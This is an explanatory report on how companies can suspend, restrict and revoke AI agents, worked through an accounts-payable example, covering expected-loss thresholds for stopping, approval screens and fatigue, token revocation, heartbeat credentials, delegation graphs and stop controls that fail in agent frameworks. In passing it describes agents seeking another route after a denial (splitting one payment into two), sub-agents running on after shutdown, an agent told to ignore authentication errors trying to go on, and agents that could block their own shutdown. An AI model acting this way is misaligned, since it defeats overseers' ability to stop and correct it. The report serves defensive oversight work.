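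Work on other systems uses similar reasoning. *PRISM* (2026), which studies assistants that offer help unasked, derives a threshold from the harm of an unwanted offer and the harm of missed help. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies monitors that stop robots, calculates the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still better than never intervening. It divides the running costs saved by ending failed attempts early by the extra cost of a false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. The figures come from ordinary logs, and the company could similarly record after each suspension whether the alarm was real and what the stop cost.

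The threshold also implies that the company should be at least H/(H + C) confident that nothing is wrong before it lets the agent continue. If 20,000 euros are at stake and a suspension costs 500, it must be 97.6 per cent sure. With 1,000 euros at stake, 67 per cent is enough. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) builds a rule of this kind into a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The more severe an action, the more confident the system must be that it fits the task, the evidence, the procedure and the agent's permissions. The agent asks before taking an action at the edge of the envelope, and escalates or refrains when an action falls outside it. For example, a security agent might isolate a suspect computer but not delete its data. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of it.

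### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average losses, so it treats a rare disaster the same as frequent small losses with the same average. A 1 per cent chance of losing 40,000 euros does not quite justify a suspension that costs 500 euros, because the threshold is 1.2 per cent. A small firm that could not survive the loss might reasonably suspend the agent anyway. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent proceed only if both the expected loss is low and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit.

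That paper also considers whether to gather more information before deciding. Suppose a call to a supplier costs 30 euros of staff time and would settle whether the bank details are genuine. If payments can safely wait ten minutes, escalating by holding them and calling costs about 30 euros, compared with an expected 455 euros for suspending on the alarm alone.

The inputs are also guesses. If the fraud would cost only 5,000 euros, the threshold for suspension rises from 2.4 to 9.1 per cent, and a 9 per cent alarm falls just short of it. H covers only harm still to come. C should include losses to other people, because a small supplier whose payment arrives a week late may suffer more than the company that suspended the agent.

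### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping an agent can do damage even when the alarm is justified. Suppose the accounts-payable agent marks an invoice as paid before sending the payment. If the company suspends the agent between the two steps, the books will show a payment that the supplier hasn't received.

Let K be the cost of such an abrupt stop, which the company bears whether or not the alarm is real. The threshold becomes (C + K)/(H + C). With K at 2,000 euros it rises to 12.2 per cent, so an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real no longer justifies an immediate suspension. Letting the agent finish its current invoice takes at most two minutes and avoids K. It puts one more payment at risk, averaging 1,000 euros, and so adds about 90 euros of expected loss. Suspending after the current invoice is then much cheaper than stopping at once or doing nothing.

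*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured what happens when agents resume partly completed work. It used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which agents write code to shop, send mail and make payments. When a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the agent usually rewrote the block and tried again. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to lasting harm. Weighting the sample to match the full set of runs gives an estimated rate of 24.6 per cent. In 20 of the 30 harmful cases the agent repeated something already done, in four it deleted the user's data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

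Ordinary coding errors caused these interruptions, so the 24.6 per cent is not a rate for suspensions. Some of the wrong orders may also have been planning mistakes that would have happened anyway. But a suspended agent faces the same difficulty when it resumes with an incomplete record of what it did. A rule that looked for repeated actions found 75 per cent of the duplications but only 41 per cent of all harm. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that an outside action may finish before the agent records it, and recommends checking the actual effect before retrying or repairing. Here, that means looking at the bank statement before paying the invoice again.

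### A decision procedure and four states

The company can put these considerations in order:

1. Decide whether the doubt concerns one action or the agent as a whole. If one payment breaks a rule, deny it. If a person could settle whether it is proper, escalate it.
2. Estimate the harm that could occur before anyone can check, and whether the company could undo it. A misfiled invoice can wait until morning, but a transfer to a stranger's account needs a hold now.
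3. Estimate the chance that the signal is real, and choose the response with the lowest expected loss.
4. Look for work that a stop would leave half done. Let a short, harmless step finish first.
5. Revoke the grant only if the investigation shows that the agent should not get it back.

Repeated denials should themselves trigger a stronger response, as they do in Claude Code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, says that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, which is a reason to count denials. An agent that is denied a payment of 25,000 euros, for example, might try two payments of 12,500.

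A state machine turns the procedure into fixed rules by listing the conditions that an agent can be in and the events that move it between them. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose four states: normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed. Repeated refusals, suspicious patterns of tool use or failed integrity checks would trigger the moves. They do not specify which event leads where. For the accounts-payable agent, the rules might be these:

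| Present state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | An alarm with a 0.7 to 7.4% chance of being real, or three refusals in an hour | Restricted |
| Normal or restricted | A stronger alarm, or a failed integrity check on the supplier file | Quarantined |
| Restricted | The finance manager finds that the alarm was false | Normal |
| Restricted | Nobody has examined the alarm within four hours | Quarantined |
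| Quarantined | A named investigator takes the case | Under review |
| Under review | The investigator finds and fixes the cause | Restricted, then normal |
| Under review | The investigator confirms that the agent is compromised | None: the company revokes the grant |

A restricted agent can make payments of up to 500 euros each, and no more than 5,000 euros a day in total. A quarantined agent is suspended and can do nothing. While under review, it still cannot make payments, but the investigator may let it read test invoices to see how it behaves. Automatic signals can reduce an agent's authority, but only a person can restore it, and those affected may need a way to appeal.

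Sharma and Shah want operators to see a clear state rather than an opaque trust score. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly. The two approaches are compatible if a written rule defines when a score triggers a move between states.

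### Whom to ask, and for how long

How well escalation works depends on the rule that triggers it. The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The agent may not notice the problem, as with the altered account number.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Agents that share a model and a supplier file are likely to make the same mistake, so an agent with access to the bank's own records would give a more independent check.

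The approver also has to be separate from the requester. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft and approve payments, but never both in the same workflow. By the same logic, the accounts-payable agent cannot approve its own request, and neither can a sub-agent it started. If the finance manager asked for the payment, someone else should approve it. The approver also needs independent information. A manager who calls the supplier should take the number from the signed contract, because whoever changed the bank details may have changed the phone number too.

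A sample policy from Microsoft for its agent software requires two approvers for deletions and for changes to production systems, with a 30-minute limit. A suitable deadline depends on how much harm a delay would do. An invoice due next week can wait a day, but a repair to a failing server may be needed within minutes. The company using the agent could pass the request to a second named person halfway to the deadline, in case the first is absent.

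If nobody answers an escalation, the usual default is to refuse the action, except where stopping could itself cause harm. The six agencies want agents to stop and escalate when in doubt. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets a policy allow, warn, deny or escalate at eight points in an agent's run, and it includes fail-closed handling for cases where the policy or its evidence breaks down. Refusal may also require undoing earlier steps. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, a travel-booking agent reserves a fare while it waits for approval and releases the fare if the escalation fails.

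### What the approver sees

An approver can answer on time and still approve the wrong thing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the agent had earlier copied individual invoice rows into the file.

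Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had each volunteer decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
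| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

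Better screens also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the detector's 109 daily alarms would take one person about an hour, while asking about all 10,000 runs would take 92 hours.

People who get too many requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that 62 per cent have switched the prompts off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. All the reports involved damage, so they don't show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may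 come from tiredness or a deadline. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

One remedy is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, so they seem to read plans, though many of those rejections may be about design rather than safety. Another remedy is to ask only about risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes risk-based screening as the only method that claims both low fatigue and high security, and found no production system using it. Claude Code's classifier now does something close to this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users must choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

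### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the finance manager approves a payment of 15,000 euros to a particular account. If the software records only that the manager approved "the payment", the amount or account could change before the money leaves. European rules for online payments already address this by tying the code that a customer enters to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

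*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and it covers exactly the action taken. It should therefore be bound to every detail of the request, work only once and expire. Trusted software should generate the approval screen from the request itself, because the agent's description may be wrong. In the paper's reference design, a separate server stores the request, and the approver's phone signs a digest of it, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The server then carries out only the stored request.

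Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks in which developers build and run agents. Of the eight in which they could measure binding, three kept the approved action fixed, one did so only partly, and four allowed it to change after approval. They could test seven for a limit on how many approvals an agent could request in one run, and none had one. By their reading, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. The audit covers the built-in approval features, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

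The researchers also tested 15 language models as automated approvers, on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests. When they saw a screen drawn from the actual request, they refused 98 per cent, but they also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of those mistaken refusals objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without them, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The set of requests was small and hand-made, and the test did not measure how human approvers would perform. At a rate of 2 per cent, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get 200 mistaken refusals a day and would still need people to review them.

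Binding does not stop approvers from tiring. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35 per cent when it always asked, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate at which approvers tire.

### Graduated response or a single off switch

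If the company's only off switch revokes the agent's authority, the best response to an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being correct is to leave the agent running, at an expected loss of 1,800 euros. If the company can also suspend the agent, the expected loss falls to 455 euros.

*ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes. Pitre says that an agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation, but an agent that is allowed to offer 10 per cent discounts and starts offering 100 per cent needs someone to "pull the plug". She says that ServiceNow can also show which business processes depend on an agent, which would help to estimate C. ServiceNow sells this mapping, so it has a commercial interest in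 her argument.

The discount example also supports denial, a simpler measure. An enforcement point that checked each offer against the 10 per cent limit would have denied the first excessive discount without anyone needing to notice the problem. Once the agent is misbehaving, suspension stops the losses as quickly as revocation does.

The six agencies also favour graduated measures. They recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. Combined with their advice to stop when in doubt, this suggests stopping only the doubtful part of the work. Their guidance gives no thresholds or test results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing an agent's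 tool calls and ends with an irreversible kill switch. AI providers treat their customers similarly. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy sets out steps from limiting a customer's access to suspending and then ending it.

Each extra step adds work, though, because someone has to write the rule, test it and apply it correctly under pressure. A response that is too mild also leaves a compromised agent with real power. If the company had capped each payment at 500 euros but forgotten to cap the daily total, the agent could still have paid out 15,000 euros an hour. An off switch is easier to test, and a night-shift employee can use it without first working out what has gone wrong.

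A company can use both graduated steps for uncertain alarms and a single switch for emergencies. The switch should suspend the agent rather than revoke its authority, because a mistaken suspension costs 500 euros and a mistaken revocation costs 5,000, so people will hesitate less to use it. It also has to work without the agent's cooperation. The Singapore Consensus cites guidance from OpenAI that agents must be designed so that they cannot block their own shutdown.

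Revocation must still be available in case an investigation confirms the most serious suspicions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the need for it is legal as well as technical. They say that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made the resulting harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent's deployment without a way to limit and revoke its authority.

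## Reaching every credential and sub-agent

Suppose the company decides at 10:00 to suspend the accounts-payable agent. The decision has no effect until it reaches every place that stores or checks the agent's authority, including the agent's token, the bank's interface, the payment sub-agent and any other service where the agent has signed in. The exposure window is the time between the decision and the last moment the agent can act. Its length depends largely on how the company set up the agent's credentials beforehand.

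### What must exist beforehand

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an organisation name an owner, a business purpose and a list of permitted tools for each agent before issuing it any credential. The organisation then registers the agent under a unique identifier, along with details such as its model, its memory stores and its right to create sub-agents. The agent's authority should be narrow and expire soon, but its identity record should stay the same, even after the agent is retired, so that an investigator can still find out what it did. At 10:00 the company can use the identifier to find the agent's tokens and the record to find its owner.

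The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants each running copy of an agent to have its own identity. It also wants each copy's token to work only with a private key that the copy holds, so that someone who steals only the token can't use it. An agent whose task overruns can extend its token a limited number of times, but can't widen its permissions by doing so.

The Alliance also calculates how much exposure long-lived tokens create. If 100 agents use 15-minute tokens for two-minute tasks, each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. At 1,000 tasks per agent per day, that adds up to a combined 21,666 hours a day in which a stolen token would still work. This total is somewhat too high, because an agent that works on one task at a time can fit only 720 two-minute tasks into a day, which would give 15,600 hours.

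Forgotten tokens have already caused a large breach. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens to get into more than 700 organisations through Salesloft Drift, a marketing tool that connects a chat agent to customers' Salesforce or Google accounts. OAuth is the most widely used standard for giving software access to an account. According to Okta, which sells identity software, the tokens were months old.

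The company also needs a record of who delegated what. OAuth lets an agent exchange one token for another, but *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that the new token contains no record of the original delegation chain. If the payment sub-agent's token came from such an exchange, the company might not know to cancel it.

Prakash's alternative is a token that grows with each delegation. The principal signs an opening block that sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations. Every agent that delegates adds a signed block with the recipient, the purpose and the permissions it is passing on. The token fails verification if a block widens the permissions. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. The system rejected all 600 attacks in testing. The company should keep its own copy of these chains, because it may have to find a sub-agent that hasn't yet presented its token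 anywhere.

### When an agent borrows a person's login

Companies can skip most of this preparation by letting the agent sign in as an employee, but its actions are then recorded as the employee's, and it gains all of the employee's permissions. If the accounts-payable agent uses the finance manager's login, for example, an investigator can't easily separate the agent's payments from the manager's in the bank's records, and the agent can approve its own payments.

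The agent is also harder to freeze when it uses the manager's account. To stop the agent, the company has to end the manager's sessions, which locks out the person who was going to check the supplier file. When the manager signs in again, the agent may regain access. If the agent has its own account, the company can suspend that account while the manager keeps working.

### Four ways to cut access

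The company can stop issuing new tokens, revoke the existing ones, send a signal to every service, or use credentials that lapse unless somebody keeps renewing them. To compare these methods, let W be the exposure window and a the time between payments. The agent can make at most W/a payments, rounded up, before it loses access.

| Method | What it depends on | Exposure window in the example | Most payments possible |
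|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tokens | The old token expiring | Up to 60 minutes | 30 |
| Revoke the existing token | The bank asking the issuer whether the token is still valid | Up to 5 minutes, if the bank reuses each answer for that long | 3 |
| Send a signal to every service | The message arriving and the bank acting on it | Up to 3 minutes, if delivery takes that long | 2 |
| Let credentials lapse | Someone stopping the renewals, and accurate clocks | Up to 41 seconds | 1 |

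The five-minute and three-minute figures are assumptions, since banks and identity services differ. Thirty payments come to about 30,000 euros. The token issued at 9:55 has 55 minutes left at 10:00, enough for 28 payments.

The company can easily refuse to issue new tokens on its own, but it needs the bank's help to revoke an existing one. OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a particular token, but like a status list, it works only if the bank checks whether the token is still valid.

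*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may already have used its token to create another token or start a job that keeps running. Cancelling the original token then removes only one of several ways the agent can act. A broader standard, Global Token Revocation, was still a draft in February 2026, according to the reference list of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

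If a revocation or signal gets lost, the agent keeps its access until the token expires, but if a renewal gets lost, the agent loses access even though it has done nothing wrong. The company can use all four methods together, with signals for speed and credentials that lapse unless renewed to cover the services that a signal fails to reach.

### Following one revocation signal

Services that check credentials separately can't protect one another. Okta makes this point about the Salesloft Drift breach, which exposed more than 700 companies within ten days. The OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, has published the Shared Signals Framework, a system for passing warnings between services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events that services can send through it, such as "session revoked" or "risk level change". *CAEP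 Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), still a draft in July 2026, sets out the minimum features that products need to work together.

In the example, the company's identity provider (the service that handles sign-ins and issues tokens) would send the event and the bank would receive it:

1. Before anything goes wrong, the bank asks the identity provider to open a stream of events. It chooses whether the provider will push events to it or whether it will poll, meaning that it asks for new events from time to time. If the bank doesn't choose, it polls.
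2. At 10:00 the company ends the agent's session. The identity provider writes a message with its own name, the intended recipient, a unique message number, the event type and the subject, which identifies the session or account. The message can also give the time of the revocation. The draft profile requires a reason for administrators, such as "supplier file under investigation".
3. The provider signs the message and delivers it.
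4. The bank gets the provider's public key from a published address and checks the signature.
5. The bank looks for every session that matches the subject. A subject can combine several properties, such as a user and a device, and the event then applies to every session that matches them all.
6. The bank decides what to do.

The last step leaves the bank largely free to choose its response. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale say that receivers "can attenuate access", and the draft profile doesn't require a particular response. The bank could end the session, limit it to reading, ask for a new sign-in or do nothing. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a much stricter response, in which a revocation at the identity provider destroys the agent's cryptographic keys. The agent's access tokens are bound to those keys, so they become useless too, at least at services that check for the key. A company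 that relies on signals should agree in advance with each service on how the service will respond and how quickly.

Delivery can also be slow. In the specification's sample message, the identity provider created the message 168 seconds after the revocation. The numbers are only illustrative, but a delay that long would give the agent time to make one or two payments. If the bank polls every ten minutes, the agent could make five. The bank can at least check for a broken stream before an emergency by requesting a verification event.

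Buyers also need to check claims of compliance carefully. The draft profile covers three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials, and reporting that a device no longer meets security rules. A product has to support only one of them to comply, so a compliant product may be unable to send or receive a session-revoked event.

The borrowed login is a problem here too. The draft requires products to support identifying the subject of such an event by email address and by an account identifier from a named issuer. Both identify an account, so if the agent shares the finance manager's account, a product that supports only these identifiers can't single out the agent. The full specification allows a message to name one session, or one user on one device, but the company can't assume that every service will understand it.

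The company also needs to know where the agent is signed in. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define a "session established" event, which a service can send to the identity provider whenever somebody signs in. The company can use these events to build up a list of the agent's sessions. The draft profile's three uses don't include these events, so the company would have to arrange them separately.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

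*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The parent agent begins producing insecure code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep publishing its changes because their tokens last an hour. Deochake calls these sub-agents "zombie agents" and proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps sending a signal.

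The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Whenever a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number, and the sub-agent signs this number together with a recent heartbeat. The service then makes four checks:

- The heartbeat is recent enough.
- The parent's signature on it is genuine.
- The sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent.
- The sub-agent's own signature is genuine.

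The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key for these checks, so they still work if it loses its connection to the company.

Once the parent stops, the last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The exposure window W has the following limit:

W ≤ credential validity + heartbeat interval + clock error.

"Credential validity" here means the maximum age of a heartbeat. The token that contains the credential can last much longer (Deochake suggests 24 hours).

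With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a clock error of up to 1 second, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The extra 10 seconds are there because the service measures age in whole intervals. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and then stops. The service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, so it accepts this one until it becomes four intervals old at 10:00:40, or until 10:00:41 if the service's clock is a second slow.

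The accounts-payable agent pays every two minutes, so it can make at most one payment in 41 seconds, and about two times in three it will make none. The company still needs a cap on the total amount paid, because a hijacked agent might make larger or more frequent payments. The 41 seconds start when the company stops the heartbeats. If it takes three minutes to notice the 10:00 signal and decide to stop them, the agent can keep paying during those three minutes as well.

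Deochake tested the idea with five agents running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini model. After the main agent stopped, sub-agents with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. Sub-agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the benefit came entirely from the earlier cut-off. At that rate, the sub-agents could make about 14,000 calls in an hour.

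In another test, Deochake told an agent to ignore all authentication errors and carry on. The agent tried, but all ten of its calls failed. Software guardrails alone had let 20 calls through. The paper reports this as zero calls after revocation, which is true only once the exposure window has closed.

Heartbeats also worked through several levels of delegation. When Deochake stopped the top agent in a four-level group of 49, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit of 8.

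The paper says that heartbeats make the exposure window 90 times shorter than OAuth does, but this compares a 40-second window with a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with five-minute credentials, the window is 7.5 times shorter. A service that checks every request with the issuer could cut an agent off in less than 40 seconds, as long as it can reach the issuer. A company could also issue 40-second tokens, but each agent would then have to contact the issuer more than 2,000 times a day. Heartbeats are most useful when a company has many sub-agents or unreliable connections, because one message from the parent serves all of its sub-agents.

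They also have several weaknesses:

- A thief who steals the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats. The company then has to tell every service to stop accepting that key, which requires a working connection. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.
- Lost messages can freeze honest agents. In a simulation in which 10 per cent of heartbeats went missing, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests, and a second delivery route reduced that to 0.01 per cent. These figures assume that messages get lost independently. A network failure that lasts longer than 40 seconds would stop every agent that depends on the connection.
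- A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but its sub-agents can then keep working for longer after it stops.
- Cutting off a single sub-agent is harder than it looks. Deochake's method is to stop sending it heartbeats while its siblings still receive them. But all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could keep going if it got a copy from a sibling.

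Stopping the heartbeat removes all the authority that depends on it. If the company wants the agent to keep reading invoices while its payments are frozen, it has to issue separate credentials for reading and paying, each with its own heartbeat.

Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security company, and ran the tests on a single workstation and simulated networks. The mathematical limit doesn't depend on the size of the system, but the rate of accidental freezes in a large company could be quite different.

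### Which sub-agents should lose authority

When a company withdraws a delegation, the simplest rule is to cut off the agent that received it and everything below it. That works if every agent has only one source of authority. But suppose the payment sub-agent works for both the accounts-payable agent and a treasury agent that repays the company's loans. If the company withdraws only the accounts-payable agent's delegation, the rule would stop the loan repayments too.

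Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. They draw the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that it delegates to. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a principal's authority reaches by following the arrows. If the company removes the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

An agent loses its authority only if every route from a principal to that agent used the withdrawn delegation. The payment sub-agent keeps working because it still has a route through the treasury agent. A sub-agent that got all its authority through the accounts-payable agent's delegation would lose that authority.

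Liu and colleagues tested this rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a common tool for connecting agents. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid source of authority, VERA preserved the agent and the simple rule cut it off. This result follows almost directly from the definition, so it mainly shows that the software works as designed, not how often real companies would run into the problem. Some evidence of that frequency comes from 28 published LangGraph applications, in which 31 of the 47 workflows had at least one component that received work from more than one other component.

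A revocation can also reach too few agents. If the accounts-payable agent's authority extends to an agent at the bank, a revocation that covers only the company's own systems won't reach the bank's agent. In the LangGraph tests, revocation limited to one organisation failed in all 880 cases where the affected agents spanned more than one organisation. VERA uses signed records of each delegation, so the bank can check for itself which agents have lost their authority. But VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to the bank, so the company still needs something like Shared Signals to do that.

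Revoking several delegations at once can also miss an agent. Suppose the company withdraws the payment sub-agent's authority from both the accounts-payable agent and the treasury agent. A program that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other source as still valid, and leave the sub-agent running with no valid authority. The program has to remove both delegations before it works out which agents are affected. In almost 40,000 simulated sets of revocations, checking them separately missed at least one agent about 21 per cent of the time.

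VERA's rule assumes that either source of authority is enough. If the company's policy requires both agents to agree before a payment goes out, losing either agent's authorization should stop the payment. The rule is also wrong for a hijacked agent, because a thief who controls the payment sub-agent can steal through the treasury agent's delegation as easily as through the other delegation. Liu and colleagues accept that a stolen key calls for revoking everything the agent holds.

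Even an honest sub-agent could misuse its remaining authority by releasing the accounts-payable agent's invoices under the treasury agent's delegation. Khan and Syed prevent this in Agent-ZTA by tying every request to the chain of delegation behind it, so an agent can't switch to another chain to avoid a restriction.

Agent-ZTA also passes restrictions upward. Suppose the payment sub-agent reads a message containing planted instructions. The accounts-payable agent may already have relied on the sub-agent's reports, so the system re-examines the work the two share. Agent-ZTA calls each line of work a branch and restricts only the affected one, so the accounts-payable agent can continue unrelated work such as filing receipts.

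In "jail", the strictest of the three modes, the branch might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not change data, publish anything or delegate to another agent. These limits apply only to permissions, so the company needs a separate sandbox to isolate the running program as well.

Restricting one branch may not be enough. If the planted instructions stay in the payment sub-agent's memory, they could also affect payments it makes for the treasury agent. The company's policy has to distinguish a problem with one piece of work from a problem with the agent itself.

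Some sub-agents may be offline when the company revokes their authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes one that returns later and presents a saved permission. In the paper's design, a central ledger records that the company has revoked the authority of the agent's whole line of descent. A checkpoint in front of each protected service checks the ledger before every action, so the returning agent is refused however long it has been away.

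The ledger also stops copies of an agent from each spending the full budget. If an agent with 100 units left splits into two, the ledger divides them between the copies. Zhu and Wang's prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases, in two versions of the software.

With the ledger, a revocation takes effect at the agent's next action, but agents can't act when the ledger is unavailable. Heartbeats let services check an agent without contacting anyone, but a revoked agent may keep working for up to 41 seconds. The ledger is probably the better choice for large payments, since a short delay does little harm and a single mistake could cost 20,000 euros.

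### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

Commercial products have only begun to cover all these places. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its software for securing agents. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch could block an agent's access to its language model through an AI gateway, which passes agents' requests to models. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for computers, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

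Subin (2026), in the CNBC report *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, writes that the tool can also prevent an agent from restarting and cut its access to the company's network. Neither of the other two accounts mentions these capabilities, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration. Subin also reports that the system can detect what agents are doing, but a person has to decide whether to cut one off and when to let it back. A CrowdStrike executive called the choice "very binary", which suggests that the switch can't restrict an agent to smaller payments or read-only access.

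Blocking the accounts-payable agent's model would stop the agent from choosing which invoice to pay, but it wouldn't cancel the agent's token. A thief who has copied the token could still use it without the model. An agent that reaches its model through another gateway would also be unaffected, and the payment sub-agent would still release the queue the next time it is due if that step runs on ordinary code.

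## Stopping actions already under way

At 9:58 the accounts-payable agent asks to pay a supplier 1,000 euros. The decision point approves the payment because it is within the agent's authority, and the payment joins the queue. At 10:00 the company freezes the agent. The payment sub-agent has its own token, which still works because the sub-agent also serves the treasury agent. At 10:02 the sub-agent releases the queue to the bank, and the money leaves despite the freeze.

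The approval was correct at 9:58, but nobody checked it again. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the sub-agent last emptied the queue at 9:47, six or seven payments are waiting by 10:00. They total about 7,000 euros at the average invoice size, or up to 140,000 if each is at the limit. Shajari cites a similar example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. A procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation.

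To close this gap, the company has to check again at the point of effect, the last place where it can stop an action from changing the outside world. For a payment, that is just before the bank accepts the instruction. The pause and cancel controls in agent software often don't make this check.

### Four promises that a stop control implies

Agent frameworks offer ways to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four promises that these controls imply:

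1. While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, no action happens twice.
4. Once the software reports that a run has stopped or timed out, the run has no further effect.

No framework makes these promises formally. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that developers can "pause graph execution". Some of the behaviour that breaks them may be deliberate, but a manager who clicks "reject" will still expect the action not to happen.

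Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Each action wrote a line to a log, which showed when it happened and how many times.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
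| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action has finished |

Khan ranks the parallel action as the most serious failure. Suppose the agent decides, in a single step, to email a supplier that a payment of 25,000 euros is on its way and to ask the finance manager to approve that payment. The framework holds the payment, but the email goes out during the pause, so even a quick rejection comes too late to stop it.

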